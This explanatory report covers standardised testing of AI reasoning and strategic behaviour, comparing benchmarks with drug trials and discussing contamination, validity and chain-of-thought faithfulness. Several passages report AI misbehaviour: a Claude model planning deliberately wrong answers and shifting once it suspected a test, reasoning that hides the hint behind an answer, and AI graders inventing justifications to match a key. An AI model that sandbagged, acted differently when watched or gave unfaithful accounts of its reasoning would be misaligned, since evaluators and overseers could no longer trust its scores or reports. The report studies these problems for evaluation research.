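# Standardised tests of reasoning and strategic behaviour in AI systems

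## What a standard test of an AI system is, and why it is compared with a clinical trial

A standard test of an AI system is a set of tasks with fixed rules for giving them, scoring the answers and interpreting the score. The rules allow two laboratories testing the same system to compare their results. AI companies quote test scores when they release a system, and governments use tests to look for dangerous abilities. Yet *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a field with almost no established standards of practice.

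Medicine has such standards, and people who want AI tested properly often point to it. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that new models should reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. In October, Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, wants an approval system modelled on the FDA's.

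The order that President Trump signed in June was much weaker than Hassett's remark suggested. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review advanced models before release, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the final text cut this to 30 days. Companies can also decline the review. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the order expressly rules out reading it as a mandatory licensing scheme.

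### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Software passes the model's output to these tools, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. The software around a model during a test is called its harness. The harness determines which tools and memory the model has and what information it receives, so the same model can score quite differently in two harnesses.

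A benchmark is a published set of items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. An item is one question, task, game or environment. If a model gets 140 of a benchmark's 200 items right, it scores 70%.

Multiple-choice items are easy to score, but open-ended answers need a grading guide and often a second language model to apply it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says the institute calibrates these automatic graders against scores from human experts. To test agents, the institute relies heavily on tasks in which the agent passes only if it finds a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. It also compares models with people, which means choosing whether those people have internet access, how long they get, whether they are paid to try hard, and whether they are experts.

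Now suppose that 60 of the 200 items, with their answers, were in the model's training data. This is called contamination, which means that the training data included test items or close variants of them. If the model got all 60 of those right, it got 80 of the other 140 right, which is 57%. A second run might well give 70% again. The test would then have high reliability, meaning that repeating it gives similar results, but poor construct validity, meaning that it does a poor job of measuring the ability it is said to measure.

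A test can lose construct validity even without contamination. The essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that tests designed for people rest on assumptions about human minds that need not hold for a machine. A medical licensing exam, for example, may be a decent measure of a human candidate, but it relies on assumptions about how much a person can memorise.

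### The parts of a drug trial

Patients can recover on their own or feel better just because they took something, and doctors can see improvement because they hope for it. Under the US regulation on drug studies, FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), the purpose of a trial is to distinguish the drug's effect from such influences.

Before testing a hypothetical migraine tablet on people, researchers would write a protocol. According to the FDA's introduction to clinical trials, *Step 3*, this plan sets out who may take part, how many people, for how long and at what dose, what the staff will measure and when, and how they will analyse the data. The migraine protocol might name freedom from pain two hours after the dose as the main outcome. Researchers fix this in advance because a trial produces dozens of measurements. With twenty unrelated outcomes and the usual one-in-twenty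 threshold for a chance result, a useless drug would appear to work on at least one of them 64% of the time.

Some patients then get the tablet and the others get a placebo, an inactive pill that looks the same. Under the regulation, the comparison can also be with another dose, no treatment, an established drug or, in special circumstances, past patients. Researchers assign patients to the groups at random, so that age, severity and any unrecorded factors differ between the groups only by chance. Blinding keeps patients, and usually the people assessing them, from knowing who got which treatment.

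The number of patients comes from a calculation. Say that 30% of people on placebo are free of pain at two hours, and the company hopes for 40% on the drug. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level, the standard formula gives the number in each group as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353.

If the company can only hope for 35%, it needs about 1,370 in each group. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the trial.

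The company also enters the trial in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov before it starts, which makes it harder to bury a failure or swap the main outcome later. Trials come in phases, and the FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safe dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
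| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | First signs of efficacy, side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Benefit in a specific population, rarer side effects | About 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Safety in wider use | n/a |

Multiplied together, those shares leave six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1.

These safeguards mostly protect internal validity, the grounds for concluding that the drug, and nothing else, made the difference. External validity is separate and concerns whether the result carries over to other patients and settings. Random assignment also does nothing for construct validity. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026) distinguishes a clinical endpoint, which is how a patient feels, functions or survives,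 from a surrogate endpoint, which only predicts such a benefit. Even a flawless trial can show that a drug changes the surrogate without showing whether anyone is better off.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) imagine a hiring system that accurately predicts how long employees stay, and an employer who reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence. But people also leave because of working conditions or a better offer, so the system could predict every departure correctly without measuring diligence.

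### Instrument, experiment and decision rule

Calls for "clinical trials for AI" tend to conflate instruments, experiments and decision rules, which are separate in medicine. A blood test is an instrument, meaning a test with fixed rules for giving it, scoring it and interpreting the score. A drug trial is an experiment, which uses instruments on groups that differ by design in one respect. Approval follows a decision rule, which sets how much and what kind of evidence a company needs before it may sell a drug.

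Most AI benchmarks are measuring instruments, and a reported score of 70% is much like a cholesterol reading from a clinic. Comparing two models' scores on the same benchmark is not a clinical trial, because the models differ in size, training data and much else, and nobody assigned those differences at random. The comparison may be a good way to choose a model, but it can't establish what caused the gap in scores.

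Some studies of AI are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), the kind of experiment described above. Kelly and colleagues reserve the term "AI evaluation RCT" for studies that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and then compare how they do. These are also known as human uplift studies. The AI system in such a study corresponds to the drug in a clinical trial, whereas a model taking a benchmark is like a patient having a blood test.

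The rules for approving a medicine can change without any change to how trials are run. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one pivotal trial, the large late-stage kind, would generally be enough to support a new medicine, BioPharma Dive reported. This ended a two-trial standard dating from the 1960s but did not change how trials are randomised or blinded. Even a convincing trial does not guarantee approval. The FDA's draft guidance calls substantial evidence of effectiveness "necessary but not sufficient", because the agency must also find the drug safe for its intended use and judge that its benefits outweigh its risks.

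A regulator can also approve a product with hardly any experimental evidence, so "FDA-style approval" does not by itself imply trials like those run for drugs. AI in medicine is the clearest case. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI-enabled device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, he could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. He searched ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, so he would have missed trials registered only elsewhere, but there would have to be a great many of those to change the overall finding.

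The FDA is now considering a different approach for some generative AI devices. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes a possible requirement that these devices demonstrate competence in their intended clinical tasks, much as a clinician would. Under such a requirement, the FDA would apply a decision rule directly to the test results, without an experiment unless it asked for one.

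The AI Security Institute believes that tests of general-purpose models are not yet good enough to support a decision rule. It considers the science too young for independent testers to certify a system as safe, and presents its own results as a snapshot.

### Reasoning, strategic behaviour and inference from unseen data

Reasoning is reaching a conclusion from given information through steps that support it. For example, someone might use a timetable to work out when a traveller who missed a connection will arrive. Researchers disagree about whether the steps matter or only the answer. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* describes a workshop where participants debated whether a human concept like reasoning applies to AI at all.

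Strategic behaviour means choosing what to do based on what other decision-makers will probably do. Bidding in an auction is strategic, unlike adding up the bids afterwards.

Inference from unseen data means drawing correct conclusions about material that was not in the system's training data, such as a new kind of puzzle or readings from an unfamiliar sensor. Contamination distorts tests of this ability the most, because a system that was trained on a test item can answer it from memory.

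### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. The difference matters most for strategic behaviour. A model may be able to bluff well in a card game but hardly ever mislead the people it works for, so a test of how well it bluffs provides little evidence of how often it misleads them.

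*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two also need different mathematics. More of a capability never lowers the chance of success. In the usual model from educational testing, a system with ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and a sets how steeply the curve rises. The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as ability increases.

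A propensity can be too weak or too strong. One of their items offers $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance, or $500 with a 1% chance. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious system takes the first, a reckless one takes the last, and both lose money. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

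P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, in this case risk aversion, and A scales the peak to 1. The slope is also steeper for narrow bands. For this item the limits are −3 and +1. With a basic slope of 1, a system at −1 succeeds every time, one at +1 about 54% of the time, and one at +3 about 4%. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for capabilities.

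Building the test is harder than writing the formula. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including competitiveness, altruism and need for power. One language model wrote 8,376 items, each meant for a particular band on a scale from −3 to +3. A second model then judged each item's band without seeing the intended one. The upper and lower limits of the two bands both matched exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both were within one level for 83.2%, though one level is a large difference on a seven-level scale. This check covers only the items and does not place any AI system on the scale, and both the intended and the judged bands came from language models.

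### Where the comparison strains

The FDA's regulation requires a drug to have the same identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form throughout a trial, so that the result applies to a particular product. Phase 3 alone can last four years, whereas developers replace AI models within months and may alter the model or its harness in between. The AI Security Institute allows a few days for its lightest automated tests and several weeks for its most thorough ones, and even that is hard to fit in before a release. The existing guidelines for trials of clinical AI do not fully solve this problem. Kelly and colleagues note that these guidelines ask researchers to report the software version and plan for updates, but still assume that the treatment does not change.

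Another difference is that a tester can compare two conditions on identical copies of the same model. The tester gives one copy the plain question and another the question with a hint, then resets both and can repeat the comparison a thousand times. A patient cannot take both the tablet and the placebo in the same state of health, which is why trials need groups and random assignment. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations*, an essay mostly about the limits of testing, counts this among the few ways in which AI is easier to evaluate than people. Even a thousand runs measure only one model, though, so they provide little evidence about the next one.

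An AI system may notice that it is being tested and respond to that, a problem with no real counterpart in pharmacology. Patients can respond to being in a trial, which blinding addresses, but the drug itself cannot. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík et al., 2025) reproduces a case in which Claude 3.7, a model from Anthropic, had reason to keep its test score below 50% and planned some deliberately wrong answers. It then wrote that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour, changed its mind and submitted correct answers, so its recorded score depended on what it took the test to be for.

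## Defining reasoning and deciding what evidence of it to score

Anyone building a test of reasoning has to define reasoning before writing questions, and then decide what counts as evidence of it. Many published tests are vague about both. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found at least one weakness in almost all of them. Reasoning benchmarks made up 18.5% of those reviewed.

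### A review of 445 benchmarks

The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, which 29 expert reviewers checked by hand. They kept 445. For each of these, the reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark measures, its tasks, its scoring and its creators' claims.

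| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Draws at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Takes all its items from whatever data was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% |
| Uses a language model as a judge, at least partly | 17.1% |
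| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that researchers widely accept. These figures depend a fair amount on who read the papers, since reviewers coded a random 46 papers twice and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that AI companies build and use in-house, and everything since 2024.

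Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Test builders should define the ability and say what falls outside it, measure only that ability, and choose items that represent the whole range of possible items. If they reuse old data, they should explain its limits. They should also check for contamination and keep some items private, report sample sizes and uncertainty, study models' mistakes, and state their reasons for thinking the test measures what they say it does.

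The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest that many AI companies use as a benchmark, does not allow calculators, so its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well a model calculates with large numbers. If a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, a model can fail because of the format alone, so Bean and colleagues suggest testing the ability to follow a format separately.

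Bean and colleagues apply their list to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths word problems. It does well on definition, since its creators describe both the ability and the kind of problem, and they wrote the problems from scratch. However, it has no private items or error analysis, and models later did much worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because some had trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but that anyone who reads its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning" needs to explain the connection.

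### Reasoning as a search

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining reasoning as a search for a connection between the information given in a problem and its goal, in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. This is narrower than a definition that counts any steps supporting a conclusion, which would include converting Fahrenheit to Celsius.

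The problem x leads to a first state s₁ = f₁(x), then to s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on up to sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁). The solver chooses each f based on the previous state and stops at the first k for which a test H(x, sₖ) equals 1, which means the search has reached its goal. Temperature conversion doesn't count as reasoning, because its steps are the same for every input.

Nwadike and colleagues contrast this with two easier ways to get a right answer, memorisation and comprehension. Memorisation reproduces text almost exactly as it appeared in training. Their example, from a large set of multiple-choice exam questions called MMLU, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who had never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could not work out the answer. Comprehension, as they use the word, means answering from learned associations that still hold when the text is reworded.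 In their example, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". Associating "people" with "populated" is enough to choose the right option.

One of their examples of reasoning comes from the 2025 AIME. Someone splits the letters A to L into six random pairs, writes each pair in alphabetical order as a two-letter "word", and lists the six words alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. There are 10,395 ways to pair the letters. If G comes first in the last word, it pairs with one of the five later letters, and the other four later letters must each pair with one of A to F, which gives 1,800 pairings. If G comes second, the last word has to be FG, which gives another 120. The probability is 1,920/10,395, or 128/693 in lowest terms, and the required answer is the sum of those two numbers,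 821. The question does not include the step of splitting the problem by G's position.

But the problem and its solution have been public since 2025, and a model trained on them can produce 821 from memory. Nwadike and colleagues make a similar point about families of problems: a model that has seen three grade-school maths problems may have to reason about the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 can treat the next as a familiar pattern. So whether a question tests reasoning depends partly on the system answering it, and a test builder can't tell just by reading the question.

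The definition is also broad. Nwadike and colleagues list web search and looking up a file as practical examples of search, and few people would call a file lookup reasoning. Others want to narrow the definition by requiring a world model, an internal simulation that lets a system predict what its actions would do. Nwadike and colleagues reply that mathematics and formal logic have explicit rules and need no such simulation, which seems right for the problems in most reasoning benchmarks.

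Their definition does give a reason to look at what models write. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each one, so it can't take extra steps within a single pass when a problem is hard. It can take more steps overall by writing down intermediate results, which researchers call a chain of thought. In an idealised setting, a model that writes t tokens before answering can carry out any computation that takes t steps. This explains why written steps can help on hard problems, but it doesn't show that a model used the particular steps it wrote, which takes more work to check.

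### Checking the steps

A tester can score the final answer, the written steps, or the answers to altered versions of the same problem. A step can be invalid, as when a solution to the letters problem adds 1,800 and 120 and gets 1,900. Even valid steps can be unfaithful, meaning that they do not reflect how the system produced its answer. For instance, the system may have memorised 821 and written the counting to fit.

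For validity, Nwadike and colleagues suggest two scores. The step validity rate (SVR) is the average share of valid steps in a solution, and the verified solution rate (VSR) is the share of solutions in which every step is valid:

SVR = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) Σₜ vⱼₜ

VSR = (1/N) Σⱼ Πₜ vⱼₜ

N is the number of solutions, Tⱼ is the number of steps in solution j, and vⱼₜ is 1 if step t of that solution is valid and 0 if it isn't. The SVR and VSR can differ widely. For example, if 100 solutions have ten steps each and 50 of the 1,000 steps are invalid, the SVR is 95%. The VSR is 50% if the invalid steps fall in 50 different solutions, but 95% if they all fall in five.

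A program can check arithmetic, formal proofs and logs of tool use. Someone has to read the solution to check other kinds of step, and readers disagree. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models labelled all of them through debate. On those 174, the physicists and the debating models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether the working contained an error. When both named a first wrong step, they picked the same one only 51.4% of the time.

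AI graders are cheaper than physicists, but an answer key easily sways their judgements. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight of them, scoring each by averaging the share of flawed solutions it flagged and the share of sound solutions it passed. Guessing gives 50%. The graders averaged 64% without the correct answer and 80% with it. Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came on solutions whose final answer was wrong, where a grader with the key can tell there is an error without reading the working. The key gave no measurable help on solutions with a correct answer but flawed steps.

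The researchers then gave seven of the graders false keys. When the key matched a flawed solution's wrong answer, the share of flawed solutions flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When the key contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new cases the grader blamed a correct step in the middle of the working. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a similar case in which a grader noticed that a solution's lines were in reverse order, made up a justification for it and gave full marks because the final answer was right. Anyone who uses AI graders to score steps should at least run them without the key as well.

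### Whether the steps reflect how the answer arose

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes written reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer only through the written steps. If some of that influence bypasses the steps, they are at best an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer.

A common test adds a hint to a question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a version in which the tester asks a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with an added statement that a Stanford professor favours one of the options the model did not choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the model's reasoning steps mention the hint.

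*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once in plain form and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the reasoning steps acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by kind of hint and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. An earlier study of two models found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

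These percentages are less reliable than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for hints about what the user believes, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. The rate also depends on which text the tester reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of cases in the models' private reasoning, but in about 28.6% in the answers shown to the user. A headline faithfulness rate means little unless the tester also reports the hint, the classifier and the text used.

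Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a hint can steer the steps, which then produce the answer, without the model ever naming the hint. Many hint tests would therefore wrongly classify incomplete accounts as false. Nwadike and colleagues note that measured faithfulness can be much higher when the tester samples more solutions per question. Zaman and Srivastava's objection is fair about what caused the answer, but someone reading the steps to find out why a model chose option B would still miss the main reason.

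Models also rationalise without planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 frontier models on ordinary questions and found reasoning that seemed to justify answers the models already favoured because of the question's wording. They acknowledge that differences in which facts a model recalls could explain some of this, but they think several lines of evidence point to rationalisation.

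A more direct approach is to change a step and see how this affects the answer. In the letters problem, a tester could replace 1,800 with 1,700 halfway through a solution and let the model finish. If the model relies on that count, its answer should become 349. If it still writes 821, either it didn't use the count or it corrected the error, and the tester needs to read the rest of the solution to find out which. Nwadike and colleagues propose reporting the share of such changes that have the expected effect.

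Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a solution contributed without altering any steps. They stopped the solution after every step, let the model finish it 50 times from there, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, a remark about checking for a mistake changed nothing, while a similar-looking later remark raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but missed many, especially in correct solutions.

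When Du and colleagues switched on a small model's longer "thinking" mode, the share of solutions that were more likely than not to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They also draw a stronger conclusion from this, that many problems are effectively solved before the response begins. That doesn't quite follow, because they estimated the odds of success by letting the model go on reasoning. A model that needed every step but rarely made mistakes would show the same high odds at the start.

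Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) present the newest measure in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. For each step, they identify the earlier steps it logically needs, then estimate how much the model's prediction of that step depends on those earlier steps (D₂) and how much more it depends on everything else the model has written (D₁). The unfaithful share is D₁/(D₁ + D₂). Across maths problems and questions that combine several facts, a larger unfaithful share went with greater uncertainty about the answer but was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right, so a tester can't infer from a high score that the steps were faithful.

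### The case for scoring only answers

One response to these problems is to ignore the steps and score only the final answer. A computer can check an answer of 821 against the answer key for free, and any two laboratories will get the same result, whereas Yeadon and colleagues ran out of resources before their physicists had read every solution. Clinical trials also measure outcomes, and can do so before anyone knows how the drug works.

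This position is strong when the items are new. Contamination can't explain a right answer to an unpublished question, and a lucky guess is unlikely if the answer is a number or a formula instead of one of four options. A flawed argument can still reach the right answer, but this seems to be rare. Yeadon and colleagues found errors in 24 of 154 solutions with right answers. In 8 the error was in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, in 7 it was in a side remark, and in 7 it was a slip that didn't affect the result.

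Only 2 of the 154 lacked a valid argument for their answer. One was about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers the last of three quantities. The model gave a reason why the second quantity falls and answered "down", which happens to be true of the third as well.

Scoring the steps can make an assessment less accurate. A strict grader would have marked down all 24 of those solutions, 22 of them for harmless errors. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) likewise found that most errors in written steps do not affect the final answer. On the physics solutions, using only the correctness of the final answer to separate flawed solutions from sound ones would have scored 89%, compared with an average of 80% for AI graders that had the key.

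The figure of 2 in 154 may be too low. The people and models who labelled the solutions could see the correct answer, which makes it easier to overlook a subtle flaw in a solution that reaches it. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of language models graded one model's solutions to the 2026 AIME. The panel found 2.31 fatal defects per solution with a wrong answer and 0.17 per solution with a right answer, which is still much more than 2 in 154. Some of the gap between 0.17 and 2 in 154 could come from what the panel counted as fatal and how AI models tend to grade.

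Answer keys also contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or made no physical sense. A physicist who answered every question correctly could therefore lose up to 16 points, a larger distortion than the one caused by arguments that reach the right answer by luck. This is mainly a reason to check the answer key before scoring.

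Steps matter more when people want the working as well as the answer. A student learning from a worked solution needs the intermediate steps to be right, and so does an engineer whose software will act on an intermediate result. *GRACE* (2026) covers another such case, in which a model should answer questions from supplied text. Here "unfaithful" has a different meaning and describes a step that departs from the text, for example by drawing on memorised facts. Of the solutions with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, so a company would learn little from answers alone about whether its system sticks to the supplied documents. Steps also matter for safety, because a system that cheats or sabotages a task can still produce an acceptable result.

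The case for scoring only final answers is currently stronger when comparing how well systems reason on new problems with open-ended answers. Scoring steps is worth the money where a program can check them or where the reasoning itself matters. The case for scoring answers alone is weaker for multiple-choice tests, because a flawed solution can still lead to the right option. *ReasoningFlow* found that errors more often left the answer unharmed in that format.

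### Altered versions of the same problem

A tester can also learn something about the process from answers alone by changing the problem. If the letters question is about H instead of G, the same approach gives 3,000 pairings out of 10,395, or 200/693, and the answer becomes 893. A system that has only memorised the original answer will still give 821.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024. As *LPDS* (2026) explains, the benchmark turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers can vary. In one problem, a 60-foot dolphin has 16 remoras attached to it, each 12 inches long. A quarter of them leave, and the task is to find the combined length of the rest as a percentage of the dolphin's length. The remaining 12 remoras total 12 feet, so the answer is 20%. If the starting number is changed to 24, the answer becomes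 30%.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) recounts two early results on language models. In the GSM-Symbolic study, adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, and in a related study, reordering the premises cut it by over 30%. Many people took such drops as a sign that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

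*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) rechecked the GSM-Symbolic result with proper significance tests. For five of the models, the difference between original and varied problems disappeared under every prompt tested. The study covers only older open models with under 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle much about current ones, but its warning that the altered problems may simply be harder applies to tests of any model. In the letters question, for example, using H splits the case where the letter comes second in two, because the last word can be either FH or GH, so a slightly lower score on the H version would not be evidence of memorisation.

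*Measuring Stability* replaces the single alteration with seven kinds at increasing strength, applied to the same 100 problems, so the result is a curve instead of a single drop in score. The stronger models handled most changes of format and wording. They did much worse on questions with impossible premises, such as one in which 20 of a dolphin's 16 remoras leave, where the right response is to say that the question has no answer. Rewording therefore no longer reveals much about strong models, and altered items are more useful when the alteration changes the right answer.

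### Pairs that count only if both answers are right

*CogRSI* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds its test on that idea. The test covers reasoning about what other people know, using pairs of short stories that differ in one fact. Suppose Ann puts her keys in a drawer and Ben then moves them to a box. If Ann watches him, she will look for them in the box, but if she has already left, she will look in the drawer. A system gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. Other pairs change whether a character is asleep, hears the truth from someone or hears a lie. The test also includes pairs in which the change should make no difference, such as whether a character has left or is asleep, to catch a system that changes its answer whenever the story changes.

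Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of questions like Ann's, or 200 questions in all. In 60 pairs it keeps track of what Ann saw. In the other 40 it uses a shortcut and answers as if everyone knows where everything is, which is right when she watches and wrong when she leaves. It gets 120 + 40 = 160 of the 200 questions right, or 80%, but gets both questions right in only 60 of the 100 pairs. A model that always used the shortcut would score 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs.

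If each problem has m versions and a system answers a fraction p of all questions correctly, the share of problems on which it gets every version right is at most p and at least 1 − m(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. At 80% accuracy, this share can be anywhere from 60% to 80% with two versions per problem and from 20% to 80% with four.

A low paired score doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because random mistakes lower it too. A model that understood every story but answered one question in five wrong at random would get both questions right in about 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), close to the shortcut's 60%. To tell the two apart, the tester has to check which version the model gets wrong. With the shortcut, all 40 mistakes are in the stories where Ann leaves, whereas if the mistakes were random, about 20 would be in each version.

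Zheng and colleagues report results by version. Their system first marks who perceived each event in a story. Running on the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with no further guidance, it got 91.7% of 320 pairs right. It scored at least 99.5% on every kind of story except one, in which a character misses an object's move to a new container, comes back and looks in that container. On those stories it scored 34.2%. Another set of pairs required inferring a character's beliefs from their actions. Even the guided versions got only about 68% of these pairs right, and only 37.2% of those in which the right answer changes.

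Pairs reveal a shortcut only if someone thought to vary it. Zheng and colleagues also let their system write its own rules for reasoning about other people, then turned the rules into code and checked them on thousands of small stories with known answers. Of the 330 rules that the check could classify as right or wrong, 286 gave a wrong answer in at least one situation within their stated scope. Rules that raised accuracy were no more likely to be correct. One rule was roughly that if B was in the room when something happened, A will believe that B knows about it. This rule fails if B was asleep. The practice stories never included a sleeping character, and none of the 96 pairs that the system had to pass before keeping a rule involved what one person thinks another knows.

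## Testing inference on problems and data the system has not seen

To catch failures like the one with the sleeping character, a test needs material the system has not seen. Testers can keep items private, write new ones, generate them with a program, simulate data whose true answer only they know, or ask about events that haven't happened yet. Each method has different weaknesses. The methods also test different kinds of inference, so a good score on one is weak evidence that a system will do well on the others.

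### Private and newly written items

Test items can be kept out of a model's training data by keeping them secret, but the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, so testers have to send the items there. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for this reason, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*. Commercial models, whose scores get the most attention, are tested on the "semi-private" set, which carries some risk of leaking because its tasks are sent to the developers. The fully private set is used for final scoring in a contest whose entrants hand over their systems.

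Keeping test questions secret also prevents honest critics from checking them. Yeadon and colleagues could find 16 bad reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because they could read the questions. Drug trials don't face this trade-off, because publishing a protocol doesn't change the drug's effect on patients.

New items avoid the problem for a while. SciConBench, a benchmark from Princeton, has AI agents draw a scientific conclusion from published evidence and compares it with one that experts wrote. This tests synthesis, the weighing of many findings against each other. The agents can search the web, so the harness blocks sources that would reveal the experts' conclusion. The best agent in the first paper scored 0.337 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards stating correct facts and leaving few out.

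SciConBench adds questions every month, but it grew only from about 9,110 questions at launch to about 9,190 in August 2026, so fewer than one in a hundred were new. The project tracks new questions separately from a fixed core set, which helps, but 80 questions is a small sample. A new conclusion can also rest on studies that have been public for years, and a model may have learned a similar conclusion from an older review. A question is new only to models trained before it appeared, and developers' stated cut-off dates are only a rough guide to when training ended, because later rounds can add newer material.

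### Generated items and the first two ARC-AGI tests

A program can produce as many new items as a tester wants, as in GSM-Symbolic. But a developer can use a similar program to produce training data, which makes the tester's new items familiar to the model.

Something like this seems to have happened to ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The test-taker has to work out the hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. This tests induction from a handful of examples. People wrote all the tasks, which need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each task has a different rule,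 so memorising old tasks was not supposed to help.

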